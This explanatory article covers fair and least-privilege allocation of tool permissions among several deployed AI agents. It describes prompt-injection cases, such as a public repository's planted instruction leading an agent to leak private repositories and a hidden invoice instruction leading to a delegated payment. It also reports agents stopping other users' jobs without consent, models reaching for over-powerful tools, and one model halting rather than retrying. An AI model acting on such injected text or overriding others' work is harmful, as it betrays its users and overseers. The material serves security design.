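# Fair allocation of tool and action permissions among multiple deployed AI agents

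## What is being granted, and when one agent's access affects another's

An organisation that runs several AI agents has to decide which tools each agent can call, which data it can read, and which actions it can take without approval. This is partly a security decision, because an agent with more access than its work requires can do more damage when it makes a mistake or an attacker misleads it. Fairness matters when the agents serve different people, or when what one agent uses up is no longer available to the others. Research on agent permissions is recent and deals mostly with security. The theory of fair allocation is much older, but it was developed for other goods and has rarely been tested on agents. Many claims about fairness between agents are therefore extrapolated from other settings.

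### Agents, tools and permissions

The word "agent" has no settled meaning. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses software developer Simon Willison's definition of an agent as a large language model that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal. A tool is a program that takes a defined set of arguments and does something such as search the web, query a calendar or send an email. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to put next week's weather forecast into a spreadsheet. The model receives the request and descriptions of the available tools, then produces structured text that names a tool and its arguments. The surrounding software, called the runtime, reads that text, runs the tool and adds the result to the model's next input. The loop continues until the model signals that the task is complete or the runtime reaches its step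 limit.

The model only proposes a call, and software outside the model can refuse it, alter it or hold it for a person's approval. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026), a review of 89 sources, treats the point before the call runs as the natural place to decide what an agent may do. Deciding earlier is difficult because the sequence of calls is not fixed in advance. It emerges as the model reads documents, tool results and messages from other agents, some of which may be untrustworthy (*Bounded Agents*, 2026).

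A permission is the right to use a given tool, read given data or take a given action, along with any limits on that right. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) defines it slightly more narrowly, as an operation paired with a resource, such as reading the issues of one code repository. The paper uses "grant" only for the policy decision that confers a permission. An agent's permission set is all the permissions it holds at a given time.

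The principal is the person or organisation an agent acts for. Computer security also uses the word more broadly. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, apply it to any entity that receives an authorisation, and Surapani and colleagues count agents among principals. The narrower sense suits questions of fairness better, since the parties who can complain of an unfair share are people and organisations. A claimant is anyone with a claim to fair treatment in an allocation, such as a user, a team or a vendor. Principal and claimant are often the same party, but a company may be the principal of all its support agents while the claimants are the customers waiting in each agent's queue.

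Least privilege is the rule that each agent holds only the permissions its task requires. Saltzer and Schroeder set it out for programs and users half a century ago, mainly because it limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves fewer programs to audit after a misuse. Organisations seldom achieve it. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's analysis in which accounts across several cloud services used only 1% of the permissions they held.

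Their example is a coding assistant connected to the code-hosting service GitHub. If the user signs in with an older, broad type of access token, the assistant gains roughly 40 tools, including 16 that can make changes, and they work on every repository the user can access. Summarising the open issues of one repository requires only two read-only tools on that repository. The extra access is dangerous. A malicious instruction in a public repository reportedly led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish them. A narrow token would have prevented that, but it would also block legitimate work if the user's next task were to fix a failing build, which requires the assistant to write code.

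Least privilege also gives no guidance on what is fair when two agents need the same resource and there is not enough for both, because it bases each agent's permissions on that agent's task alone.

### Five levels at which an owner can narrow a grant

There are many options between giving an agent full use of a tool and withholding it. Surapani and colleagues distinguish five levels at which least privilege applies: the tools an agent can see, the individual call, its arguments, the data returned, and the authority the agent may pass on to others.

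The most familiar limits are on which tools an agent can see. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) treats the visible tool set as an agent's standing authority, meaning the power it holds whether or not the current step requires it. Hiding a tool removes the power to use it but doesn't restrict how the agent uses the remaining tools. For example, a support agent that sees only an email tool can still send any message to any address.

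A limit on calls lets an agent use a tool only when its current step requires it. The same support agent may need to send email after resolving a case, but not while reading the ticket. Having a person approve each call is difficult in practice because one user request can trigger between 5 and 20 calls, according to *ToolMinimize* (2026).

Arguments are the details of a call, such as the recipient, the record, the file path or the amount of money. Ordinary access credentials are poorly suited to restricting these. Surapani and colleagues point out that a standard permission to send email doesn't specify the task or who may receive the message. *ToolMinimize* aims to expose less private data by intercepting each call after the model has filled in the arguments and before the tool runs. It requires no change to the model or the tools, although it is most accurate when a tool's description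 marks which fields are strictly necessary.

An owner can also allow a query but restrict what it returns. A support agent that looks up a customer might receive the order history with the payment details blanked out.

The remaining level is delegation. Agents often split a task among sub-agents, and each sub-agent should receive no more authority than its part requires. Surapani and colleagues describe a case in which a user authorises an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains hidden instructions to make a payment. The agent passes the payment to a finance sub-agent without passing on the read-only restriction, and the payment system accepts the request because the credential is valid.

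Two agents with the same list of tools can therefore have very different access, for example if one may send email immediately and the other has to wait for approval. Comparing agents by job title is even less precise. Surapani and colleagues observe that a role such as "support assistant" covers permissions that ought to vary with the user, the customer relationship, the state of the ticket and the sensitivity of the data.

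### When granting one agent access costs another

Most permissions can be copied. If a company lets a second agent read its product documents, the first can still read them as before. When an agent lacks a permission that it needs and its peer has, the owner can usually remove the inequality by granting it to that agent too, and the main reason to refuse is risk.

A budget, by contrast, shrinks when an agent shares it. In *Concordat* (2026), a software framework for LLM agents, an agent that hands work to another must give the second agent part of its own budget of tokens (the units of text that models process and providers charge for), tool calls and dollars, so the two cannot spend the same allowance twice. This depends on careful programming. An early version accepted negative amounts, so an agent could increase its own budget by giving another agent a negative allowance.

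There are four situations in which access for one agent can leave another agent's claimants worse off, and they often overlap.

**Capacity is limited.** *Agent Contracts* (2026) lists token budgets, limits on calls to outside services and computing time as resources that agents share, and raises the question of how to divide a parent budget among them. One user can already exhaust a shared budget by accident, as in an anecdote in *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) about a student who used up an entire course's tokens. Human attention is also limited. If a person must approve certain actions, agents can take those actions only as fast as that person can approve them.

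The best evidence on agents comes from *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026), which gave each of 4 to 16 researchers an agent. All the agents drew on one overnight token budget, set below total demand, and each could submit jobs and message the others. Teams running Claude Opus 5 achieved 30% of the best possible value of completed work, compared with 64% for a single agent that served all the researchers. With Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 12% and 32%. Many agents never acted. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. The agents had the same tools, so equal permissions evidently do not guarantee that each user gets any use out of them.

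**An action is exclusive.** Some actions are open to only one agent, or to only one at a time. In another of the tests by Paliskara and colleagues, four agents each tried to get a software fix into a shared release, but they had only one or two test machines and too little time for all the fixes. In a third, agents sought urgent appointments at a fully booked clinic, where each booking meant moving a patient who already had a slot. The experimenters counted a booking as successful only if the displaced patient also received a new appointment, which is a judgement about what one patient's agent owes to other patients.

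**Agents share one tolerance for risk.** *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) simulates fifty purchasing agents at a company that will accept $250,000 of exposure in a trading day. Each agent may place orders of up to $50,000, subject to a limit on how often it orders. When a price alert made buying attractive to all the agents at once, every order passed its own check, but total exposure exceeded the company's tolerance in all 300 runs, averaging 2.4 times that amount. Exposure stayed within the tolerance with ten agents and reached 48 times the tolerance with a thousand.

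A shared account that counted each order against the common limit before allowing it kept every run within that limit by admitting only 14% of the rush. The researchers chose the simulation's parameters, so the exact multiples matter less than the mechanism, which is that one agent's order can use up the room for another's when they share a limit. Database researchers had already described a similar problem with human analysts. *DProvDB* (2023) concerns a privacy budget, which caps how much the answers to all queries may together reveal about individuals. It describes how an outside analyst with low privileges could ask first and use up the budget, leaving nothing for internal analysts with higher privileges.

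**Principals compete.** In this case, any number of agents may be able to hold the same permission. Two sellers' agents can read the same market data without using it up, but either seller would gain from being the only one with access, and a firm that controls the data and also sells in the market has a motive to keep rivals out. The legal dispute about rival assistants on Google's Android system is of this kind. Competition can also be built into a shared task. Paliskara and colleagues had travellers' agents arrange a group booking in which the payments had to add up to the listed price, so a smaller payment by one traveller meant a larger one by somebody else.

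In their test with the token budget, agents had permission to stop or shrink other users' jobs. Agents running GPT and Qwen models did so without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run on average, Sonnet 5 agents 0.59 times and Opus 5 agents never. Sonnet 5 also judged whether consent had been given, so these counts call for some caution. Runs with such interference usually scored higher overall than runs of the same scenario without it. An owner who looked only at the total score would therefore be inclined to keep the permission, although the users whose jobs were stopped or shrunk would have grounds to object.

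### A worked example

This example uses an invented company with four agents, and all the figures are made up. East and West are support agents that do the same work, Refunds pays customers back, and Research maintains the product documents. The company controls seven permissions and has given each a risk weight, a number that reflects how much harm its misuse could do.

| Permission | Risk weight | East | West | Refunds | Research |
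|---|---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| Read tickets | 2 | needs | needs | needs | |
| Read customer records | 3 | needs | needs | needs | |
| Send external email | 3 | needs | needs | | |
| Issue refunds | 3 | | | needs | |
| Browse the web | 2 | | | | needs |
| Read product documents | 1 | needs | needs | | needs |
| Edit product documents | 2 | | | | needs |
| **Total weight** | **16** | **9** | **9** | **8** | **5** |

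The next table gives the workload. A support case takes 10 queries to the customer records and a refund case takes 5. One in five support cases and every refund case need a person's approval.

| | East | West | Refunds | Total demand | Hourly capacity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cases an hour | 90 | 30 | 60 | 180 | |
| Record queries an hour | 900 | 300 | 300 | 1,500 | 1,000 |
| Human approvals an hour | 18 | 6 | 60 | 84 | 60 |
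| Cases resolved if the agent may send email without approval | 95% | 90% | | | |
| Cases resolved if it may not | 70% | 40% | | | |

East, West and Research can all read the product documents at once without conflict. Agents do compete for record queries and approvals, because demand exceeds capacity by 500 queries and 24 approvals an hour. Each query East makes leaves one fewer for West or Refunds. Email is less clear-cut, because the company could let both support agents send it without approval, but every unreviewed message adds to the company's overall risk. If the company will accept that risk from only one of them, it has to choose between a gain of 25 percentage points for East, which handles three times as many cases as West, and a gain of 50 points for West.

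## Working out what each agent needs

Somebody at the company had to judge each "needs" in the example table. An owner rarely starts with such a table and has to find out what every agent does, which permissions that work requires, and whether the resulting sets are too wide or too narrow. This matters for fairness as well as security, because a team whose agent lacks a permission it needs to finish its work has a stronger complaint than a team whose agent merely has fewer tools than another.

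### Six steps from tasks to permission sets

The owner lists the tasks, lists the permissions, sets a role ceiling, derives a permission set for each task, removes forbidden combinations, and tests the result for over-grants (permissions given but not needed) and under-grants (permissions needed but not given). In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) tested the role ceiling, task sets and forbidden combinations together on data from an invented company. Practical guidance and separate tests support the other steps.

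Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents* (2026) advises organisations to design roles around discrete tasks instead of teams or organisation charts. Its examples are small tasks, such as creating a draft ticket or summarising documents with a given label. Permissions based on job titles would include whatever access people in those jobs have accumulated over the years.

The list of permissions should be detailed enough to separate safe uses from dangerous ones. Microsoft recommends limits by resource (such as one workspace), by data (such as one sensitivity label) and by operation (such as read, write or export). If the only read permission covers the whole database, the owner can't let an agent read product prices without also exposing customer addresses.

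The role ceiling is the largest permission set that any agent in a given role may receive. It does not depend on how a task is worded, so an attacker cannot raise it by rewriting the task description. But it is a poor guide to what a single task requires. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a company that may let an agent pay up to $500 per transaction. If a user tells the agent to pay $100, it should not be able to pay $499. A ceiling can also be too low. Five of Noyan's 600 tasks needed a permission outside their department's ceiling.

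The owner looks for the smallest set of permissions within the ceiling that lets an agent complete its task. There may be more than one such set. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) describes cases in which either of two permissions is enough, neither includes the other, and Microsoft gives both the same privilege rating. For example, an agent that has to say when a parcel will arrive might find the answer in either the order database or a shared mailbox of courier notices. The paper generated its tasks from published permission tables, so it does not show how often deployed agents face this problem. Risk weights can break some of these ties. Where they can't, the owner should at least make the same choice for every agent that does the same work, so that agents with identical needs don't end up with different access for no reason.

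Some permissions are acceptable alone but dangerous together. The best-known case is what Simon Willison named the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. The agent that reportedly published its user's private GitHub repositories had all three. The owner can remove one of the three, or make an exception for work that clearly requires them all. The owner also needs to check the whole group of agents for dangerous combinations spread across several of them, including those that separation of duty forbids.

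The last step is to test the permission sets. *Aletheia* (2026) does this for coding agents whose instruction files request particular permissions. It runs a coding task in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) with all the requested permissions, then repeats the task with individual permissions removed. If the agent still completes the task, the missing permission was probably an over-grant. If it fails, removing the permission would create an under-grant.

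Removing one permission at a time can mislead when one permission can substitute for another. If an agent needs either of two permissions, it still succeeds when only one is removed, so both look unnecessary, but it fails when both are removed. The owner therefore has to retest the final set as a whole. Agents also vary from run to run, so a single success or failure is weak evidence.

### How much granted access goes unused

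Unused access is the easiest sign of over-granting to collect, because logs often record which permissions an account uses. Parkinson and colleagues cite the analysis in which cloud accounts used only 1% of their permissions, as well as a study of 447,000 GitHub workflows (automated jobs attached to code repositories) that found 99.8% of them over-privileged. Those figures describe conventional accounts and scripts, and there is less evidence on agents. In *MiniScope*, Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025) identified six over-privileged deployments among real connectors, which link assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude to services like Gmail.

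These figures need careful reading because an unused permission may still be necessary. For example, an agent may go a normal year without using its permission to restore a backup, but still need it when a disk fails. *CreepScope* (2026) separately measures excess authority that an agent never needed and authority that it once needed but kept after finishing. Smaller initial grants reduce the first kind, and earlier expiry reduces the second.

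Microsoft describes how agents typically end up with excess permissions. A team gives an agent a broad read-only role because that is quick. Later the workflow expands from finding problems to fixing them, so the agent needs write access. The team then grants broader access than it intended instead of redesigning the role.

### Permissions fixed at deployment, set per task or set per step

A permission set fixed at deployment is the simplest to run. The owner reviews it once, an auditor can read it, and no software has to infer what the agent needs. It suits an agent with a narrow, repetitive job, where each task needs nearly all the permissions the job does. It gives an agent with varied work unnecessary access, because every task runs with all the permissions the whole job might require.

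Setting permissions for each task gives a closer fit. Companies have rarely done this for employees because changing someone's access for every assignment would take too much time. But an agent's task arrives as text, so software can read it and choose the permissions before work begins. Noyan, in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, adds the security argument that an agent cannot misuse a credential it does not have, however capable or evasive it is. Setting permissions in advance can miss needs that only become apparent during the work. For example, an agent sent to repair a failing build may discover that the fault is in a repository it cannot access.

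Setting permissions at each step can deal with this, and also lets the system withdraw a tool between uses. But the system then has to make many more decisions, and it makes them after the agent has started to read content that may be malicious. Having people make those decisions instead is not reliable. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts.

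Owners can combine the three. Microsoft recommends a small permanent baseline with temporary additions when a workflow requires them. Noyan would apply the role ceiling and the task set before the agent starts, and check for forbidden combinations while it runs.

### Measuring the gap between roles and tasks

Noyan's evaluation is useful because it compares role-level and task-level access on the same tasks. The dataset contains 600 prompts for six departments of an invented company, TechCorp. Each prompt is labeled with the minimum permissions it requires, out of 15. An independent expert's labels agreed almost perfectly with the originals (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.967). Four permissions have a risk weight of 3, eight have a weight of 2 and three have a weight of 1, so an agent with all 15 has a total weight of 31.

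A classifier reads each task description and gives every permission a confidence score, and the system grants those that score above a threshold. Noyan trained RoBERTa-large, a language model with 355 million parameters, on 500 of the tasks. Training took about fourteen minutes on one graphics processor. Noyan then used the remaining 100 tasks to compare the model with Claude Haiku 4.5, which received the list of permissions and six examples, and with a simple baseline that scores words by their frequency.

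| | Word-frequency baseline | Claude Haiku 4.5 | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tasks with at least one over-grant | 33% | 42% | 23% |
| Tasks with at least one under-grant | 43% | 11% | 21% |
| Average risk weight of over-grants per task | 0.95 | 1.12 | 0.63 |
| Precision | 0.765 | 0.842 | 0.897 |
| F1 score | 0.70 | 0.886 | 0.881 |

Precision is the share of granted permissions that the tasks needed. The F1 score combines precision with the share of needed permissions that the classifier granted. Noyan calculated both for each permission and then averaged each score across permissions.

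RoBERTa-large granted fewer unneeded permissions, while Haiku left fewer tasks without permissions they needed. Their F1 scores are almost equal, so an owner who looked only at that score would miss the difference. Noyan prefers RoBERTa-large as a security gate because granting too little gives an attacker nothing to use, though a refusal still hurts whoever wanted the task done. Noyan describes Haiku as a frontier model, but it belongs to Anthropic's line of smaller models, so a larger one might well do better. With only 100 test tasks, each task counts for a full percentage point, so small differences mean little.

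The thresholds control the balance between the two errors. Some settings use one threshold for all permissions, and others require more confidence to grant a high-risk permission than a low-risk one.

| Threshold for high / medium / low risk | RoBERTa: over-grant weight | RoBERTa: tasks with an under-grant | RoBERTa: precision | Haiku: over-grant weight | Haiku: tasks with an under-grant | Haiku: precision |
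|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.8 for all | 0.42 | 27% | 0.941 | 0.67 | 22% | 0.895 |
| 0.8 / 0.6 / 0.4 | 0.53 | 21% | 0.915 | 0.91 | 14% | 0.865 |
| 0.7 / 0.5 / 0.3 | 0.63 | 21% | 0.897 | 1.12 | 11% | 0.842 |
| 0.5 for all | 0.65 | 22% | 0.898 | 1.12 | 11% | 0.848 |
| 0.6 / 0.4 / 0.2 | 0.72 | 18% | 0.885 | 1.26 | 11% | 0.816 |
| 0.5 / 0.3 / 0.1 | 0.97 | 16% | 0.832 | 2.88 | 10% | 0.697 |

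The comparison of the three classifiers used 0.7/0.5/0.3 for RoBERTa-large. Noyan recommends 0.8/0.6/0.4, which cuts the over-grants further and leaves no more tasks short.

Before running the experiments, Noyan set a standard the system had to meet before it could be used to block access in a real company. Fewer than 10% of tasks could have an under-grant, and precision had to be at least 0.90. No setting met the under-grant limit. Haiku's most permissive setting came closest, at exactly 10%, but its precision was only 0.697. The system could still run in a mode that logs excess access without blocking anything, so an under-grant would not stop a task.

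A few permissions caused most of the over-granting. At the recommended setting, permission to read the database accounted for 25% of RoBERTa-large's over-grants and 34% of their total weight. Noyan estimated that using a fixed list instead of the classifier for external email would raise precision from 0.915 to 0.940 and reduce under-grants from 21% to 18%. Noyan concludes that owners would gain more from finer permissions, such as separate ones for sensitive and ordinary data, than from a better classifier. That is plausible for over-grants, but under-grants were spread almost evenly across twelve permissions, so splitting one or two permissions would not solve that problem.

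Noyan then measured how much risk weight each mechanism removes compared with granting all 15 permissions for every task. Role ceilings alone removed 27.9%, and ceilings with the task classifier removed 84.4%. This suggests that a company relying only on roles leaves most of the avoidable exposure in place.

The 84.4% counts every permission removed, including those that a task needed, so a system that granted nothing would score 100%. The classifier alone removed 84.2%, and the last 0.2 points came entirely from two tasks in which the ceiling removed a permission that the task needed. With both mechanisms, 23% of tasks had an under-grant. But most of what the classifier granted was necessary. It left an average weight of about 4.9 out of 31, of which only 0.53 was over-grants.

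Three rules forbidding certain pairs of permissions removed nothing further, because the classifier had left no forbidden pair. Noyan also applied the rules directly to the role ceilings, to simulate an attacker bypassing the classifier. This cut the ceilings of three departments by between 11.5% and 13.6%, but it also blocked 31% of legitimate tasks in Data and Analytics, 22% in Security and 6% in Engineering. The other three departments lost no tasks. Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 needed only one permission from a forbidden pair, but lost it because their department's ceiling also included the other. Checking the rules only when an agent tries to use the second permission should avoid this, although Noyan has not tested it.

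The rules affected teams unevenly, which matters for fairness. They stopped almost a third of one team's tasks but did not hinder three other teams, even though they exempted departments whose written duties required a given combination. An owner that monitors only the average under-grant rate would not notice this difference.

The classifier relies on the task description, so an attacker who can alter it, for example by planting instructions, can make the classifier grant more permissions than the real task needs, up to the role ceiling. All 600 tasks were legitimate, so the study does not measure how often such an attack would work. The training and test tasks also came from the same six departments, so the classifier might do worse for a new team.

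### Systems that derive or enforce narrow sets

OAuth is the standard that lets a user authorise an application to act on their account at another service without giving it the password. Sharma and colleagues note that OAuth can authorise an agent to make transfers but doesn't tie that permission to a specific one, such as sending $100 to Bob. Their system, PAuth, uses the task as the authorisation. Each service works out from the user's request which call it should expect. If the user asks to pay a quarter of a Citi credit balance from a Chase account, Chase expects a payment to Citi of a quarter of that balance. Citi signs the balance it reports, so the agent cannot alter it before it reaches Chase. If the balance is $400, Chase accepts a payment of $100 but asks the user about a payment of $101.

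In tests on 100 legitimate tasks and 634 adversarial calls, PAuth accepted every task and blocked every adversarial call. The adversarial calls changed details such as the amount or recipient, substituted another tool, or skipped a condition the user had set. Of the legitimate tasks, 44 needed at least three calls, which a user would otherwise have had to check one by one. The perfect score depends on demanding assumptions: the task must be unambiguous, the user must review it carefully before submitting it, and every service must run a language model that translates it correctly. Many requests to office agents, such as "sort out this customer's complaint", do not specify a recipient or an amount, so PAuth would have little detail to check calls against.

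MiniScope, by Zhu and colleagues, selects from OAuth's existing permissions. It groups the tools that each permission covers and arranges the groups in a hierarchy, treating groups with more tools as broader and more sensitive. The agent submits a plan, and an optimisation program calculates the smallest set of permissions that covers it. The user approves any permissions the agent hasn't already been granted, and MiniScope checks each call against the granted permissions. Counting tools is a rough guide to harm, since one tool that deletes files can do more damage than ten that read them.

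The researchers tested MiniScope on artificial requests for ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom. It increased running time by 1% to 7%. When they asked language models to choose the smallest set of permissions instead, proprietary models reached 70% to 83% optimality and open models 20% to 34%. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, the confirmation rate ranged from 18% to 60%, depending on the type of user. MiniScope doesn't stop misuse of a granted permission, such as sending an email to the wrong address.

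*Progent* (2025) can restrict the arguments an agent passes to a tool as well as which tools it can use. A language model writes rules from the user's task, such as allowing the agent to send email to only one address, and updates them as the work proceeds. Ordinary software, rather than a model, checks each call against the rules and determines whether a proposed update would widen or narrow the agent's access. Progent applies narrowing updates automatically but requires approval for widening ones. Its central result is a formal guarantee that access cannot grow without approval during a task. The guarantee does not cover mistakes in the initial rules, which still depend on how well the model understood the task.

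According to *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026), AgenTRIM (Betser, Giloni and colleagues, 2026) restricts the tools an agent can see at each step. For example, an agent could lose its payment tool while it reads email and regain it when a payment is due. However, it could still choose the most powerful of the visible tools.

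### How well models judge their own needs

Several of these designs ask a language model to decide what a task requires, so it matters how well models do this. *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* (Yan, Weng and colleagues, 2026) introduces AuthBench, a benchmark of 120 command-line tasks that is unrelated to Sharma and colleagues' benchmark of the same name. A model reads the instruction and the computing environment, then writes a policy listing which files the agent may read, write or execute.

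*Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) reports that frontier models left out permissions that later steps needed and granted others that were unused or sensitive, even though every model was instructed to follow least privilege. A stricter instruction might remove some unneeded permissions but would not supply the missing ones. An owner can use a model's list as a first draft, but should then test it for both missing and unneeded permissions.

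Models also tend to choose more powerful tools than they need when they aren't told to minimise access. *FORTIS* (2026), a benchmark, tests ten models without that instruction, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. It first asks a model to choose a skill, meaning a documented package of instructions and tools, and then tests whether the model stays within the skill it has been given. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) reports that FORTIS found substantial over-privilege.

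Another experiment tested whether clearer labels would help. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues gave eight models 544 tasks, each with three standard tools and three needlessly powerful ones. Any of the six could do the job. The first call to each standard tool failed with a temporary error, but a second call would have succeeded.

The researchers counted how often a model used a powerful tool before it had tried all the standard ones. With no guidance, the largest Qwen model, Qwen3.5-397B, did so in 38.4% of tasks. The rate fell to 19.1% when each tool's description stated its level of privilege, to 9.9% with an instruction to prefer the least powerful tool, and to 2.9% with both. The descriptions alone mostly delayed the problem, because the model tried each standard tool once and then turned to a powerful one. Even with both measures, it used a powerful tool at some point in 39.3% of tasks.

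Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely chose a powerful tool, but it often stopped and reported the errors, and without guidance it completed only 19.9% of tasks. The two small Qwen models seldom chose a powerful tool when nothing failed. An owner that tests agents only when all their tools work may therefore underestimate how much access they will try to use. Labels and instructions are easy to add, but the permission set still has to exclude tools that the agent should never use.

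### Applying the procedure to the four agents

If the invented company gave all seven permissions to all four agents, each agent would have a weight of 16, for a total of 64. Giving each agent only what it needs produces weights of 9 for East, 9 for West, 8 for Refunds and 5 for Research, for a total of 31, which is 52% lower.

A broad role would remove less. If the company put East, West and Refunds in a single "customer operations" role with everything that any of the three needs, each would have a weight of 12. With Research at 5, the total would be 41, a reduction of only 36%. The over-grants would have a combined weight of 10: East and West would gain the power to issue refunds, and Refunds would gain email and product documents.

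The company could go further and give East its email permission only while it sends a reply. East's weight would then be 6 for the rest of the case. Taking email away from both support agents altogether instead would raise the share removed from 52% to 61%, but both agents would be under-granted because neither could write to a customer.

The support agents have no over-grants, but they fail the check on combinations. East and West read tickets written by outsiders, look up private customer records and send external email, which together make up the lethal trifecta. They need all three to do their work. The company could let them email only the address on the ticket they are handling, so that a malicious ticket could not make them send another customer's records to any other address. An attacker who opened the ticket could still receive a reply, so the company would also need to restrict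 record queries to that ticket's customer.

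## Comparing one agent's permissions with another's

Once each agent has a tested permission set, a team may ask why its agent received less than another team's. The owner must decide what counts as less. It can check whether one set contains the other, add up the permissions (with or without risk weights), or work out what each agent can bring about. These methods sometimes give different results, so the choice of method can determine whether a complaint looks justified.

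### When one set contains another

The most cautious comparison is set inclusion. If agent B holds every permission that agent A holds and at least one more, B has more access, however the owner weights the permissions.

Inclusion works well for checking a change to a single agent's permissions. In *Automatically Reducing Privilege for Access Control Policies*, D'Antoni, Ding and colleagues generate a more restrictive version of an existing policy for Amazon's cloud services. If the new policy allows only requests that the old one allowed, a reviewer can tell that it is tighter without weighing one permission against another.

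Inclusion often can't be used to compare agents with different jobs. In the invented company, East and Research share only the permission to read product documents, and each has permissions the other lacks. Of the six pairs among the company's four agents, only East and West can be compared this way, and their permissions are equal.

The owner also has to compare the limits on each permission, since a list of tool names leaves out most of what matters. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested software that decides whether to allow an agent's proposed call. It presented the software with thousands of calls that the agent's task did not need and measured the share allowed, weighted by harm. In one task, the agent has to raise a standing rent payment, while an attacker wants it to redirect a different standing payment. Both calls use the same tool. A rule that listed only the permitted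 tools let through 35.5% of the unneeded calls by weight, and a rule that also fixed the arguments let through 0.2%. The researchers wrote the second rule from the correct answers, so its result shows what is possible rather than what a product achieves.

### Counting permissions

Counting permissions always gives a ranking, and economists reached the same method for comparing sets of options. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, show that counting is the only way to rank sets by the freedom they offer if three plausible axioms hold: all sets with a single option are equal, two options offer more freedom than one of them alone, and adding the same new option to two sets does not change their order. A common objection is that counting treats a choice between a red car and a blue car as offering as much freedom as a choice between a red car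 and a train.

Two of these axioms fail for permissions. Single permissions are not equal. The Refunds and Research agents each hold three permissions, but only Refunds can pay out money. Adding the same permission to two sets can also have different effects. Email completes the lethal trifecta for an agent that already reads outsiders' tickets and private records, but not for one that reads only public documents.

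An owner can count allowed requests instead of permissions. *Quacky*, by Eiers, Sankaran and colleagues, translates a cloud policy into a logical formula and counts its solutions, which shows which of two policies is more permissive and by how much. *Synthesizing Access Control Policies using Large Language Models* (2025) separately counts the requests that only the first policy allows and those that only the second allows. These counts show when each of two agents can do something the other cannot, which a single total would not show.

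The result still depends on how many items there are to request. If the company has 10,000 customers and 200 product documents, East's permission to read records covers fifty times as many items as Research's permission to edit documents. That ratio reflects the size of the database and is a poor guide to harm.

### Adding up risk weights

Risk weights make a dangerous permission count for more than a harmless one, so they can change which permissions an owner worries about. When Noyan scored a permission classifier, external email was not among the three permissions the classifier over-granted most often, but it ranked second after weighting by risk.

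With the company's original weights, East totals 9 and Research 5. Suppose the company sells gas boilers and customers follow its product documents when they install them. If a hostile web page led Research to publish a wrong instruction, someone could be injured. But the customer records turn out to contain little beyond names and order numbers, and the company has limited each email to the address on the ticket. The company might then revise its weights as follows.

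| Permission | Held by | Original weight | Revised weight |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Read tickets | East | 2 | 1 |
| Read customer records | East | 3 | 2 |
| Send external email | East | 3 | 2 |
| Read product documents | Both | 1 | 1 |
| Browse the web | Research | 2 | 3 |
| Edit product documents | Research | 2 | 3 |
| **East's total** | | **9** | **6** |
| **Research's total** | | **5** | **7** |

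Research now has the larger total, although neither agent has gained or lost a tool.

The ranking reversed only when the company changed its mind about which permissions are more harmful. As long as it considers customer records and email at least as risky as browsing and editing, East stays ahead whatever weights it picks. An owner can check whether each permission in one set can be paired with a different permission in the other set that is at least as risky. If so, the ranking does not depend on the exact weights.

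Where no such pairing exists, the spacing of the weights matters. Published scales differ widely, and none of those described here is based on measured losses. The heaviest weight is three times the lightest in Noyan's scale, ten times in *Recursive Governance* (2026) and twenty-seven times in *Ajar*. In their experiment on privilege labels, Parkinson and colleagues scored tools that write data at 3 or 4 out of 10 and tools that administer a system at 8 or 9.

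In *Ajar*, changing the weights reverses the order of two defences. The paper compares defences rather than agents, but the arithmetic is the same. Its default weights rise from 1 to 3, 9 and 27 as calls become harder to undo and affect more people. With those weights, a defence called Permission Assistant let through 8.1% of unneeded calls and one called CaMeL let through 9.0%. With equal weights, the figures were 20.7% and 11.0%, so CaMeL was tighter. CaMeL was also tighter when each weight was double the one before. Sharma and colleagues conclude that their results depend on the order of the tiers and not on the exact weights. That is fair for their overall ranking, which stayed largely intact, but not for this pair. The gap between the two under the default weights was also small enough for their order to change between repeated runs.

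Even in a weighted total, many low-risk permissions can outweigh a few high-risk ones. *Recursive Governance* gives the example of a read-only indexing agent with dozens of connections. The paper assigns a weight of 0.5 to reading internal data, so forty such connections would add 20 points, the same as four tools for irreversible actions such as wire transfers. It therefore caps the tool score and treats the breadth of an agent's access separately from its severity.

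A total also lets one permission make up for another. An agent that could read customer records, send email and issue refunds would have a weight of 9 on the original scale, the same as East, but it could look up a customer, pay them and write to them about it. *Trust Is Not a Score* examines the same problem in systems that add up several warning signals and refuse an action when the total exceeds a threshold. It proves that, under certain conditions, the threshold must be no higher than the smallest weight for the sum to refuse every action that a single signal should block. Of 114 settings tested, 30 met the standard.

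Finally, a total describes an agent's permissions at one moment. Parkinson and colleagues' proposal for elastic least privilege would also measure "authority-time", elevated authority added up over the time an agent holds it. If East has its email permission for a tenth of each case, its weight is 9 while it sends a reply and 6 otherwise, an average of 6.3. That is less than the 8 that Refunds holds all day, although East has the higher peak.

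### From permissions to reach

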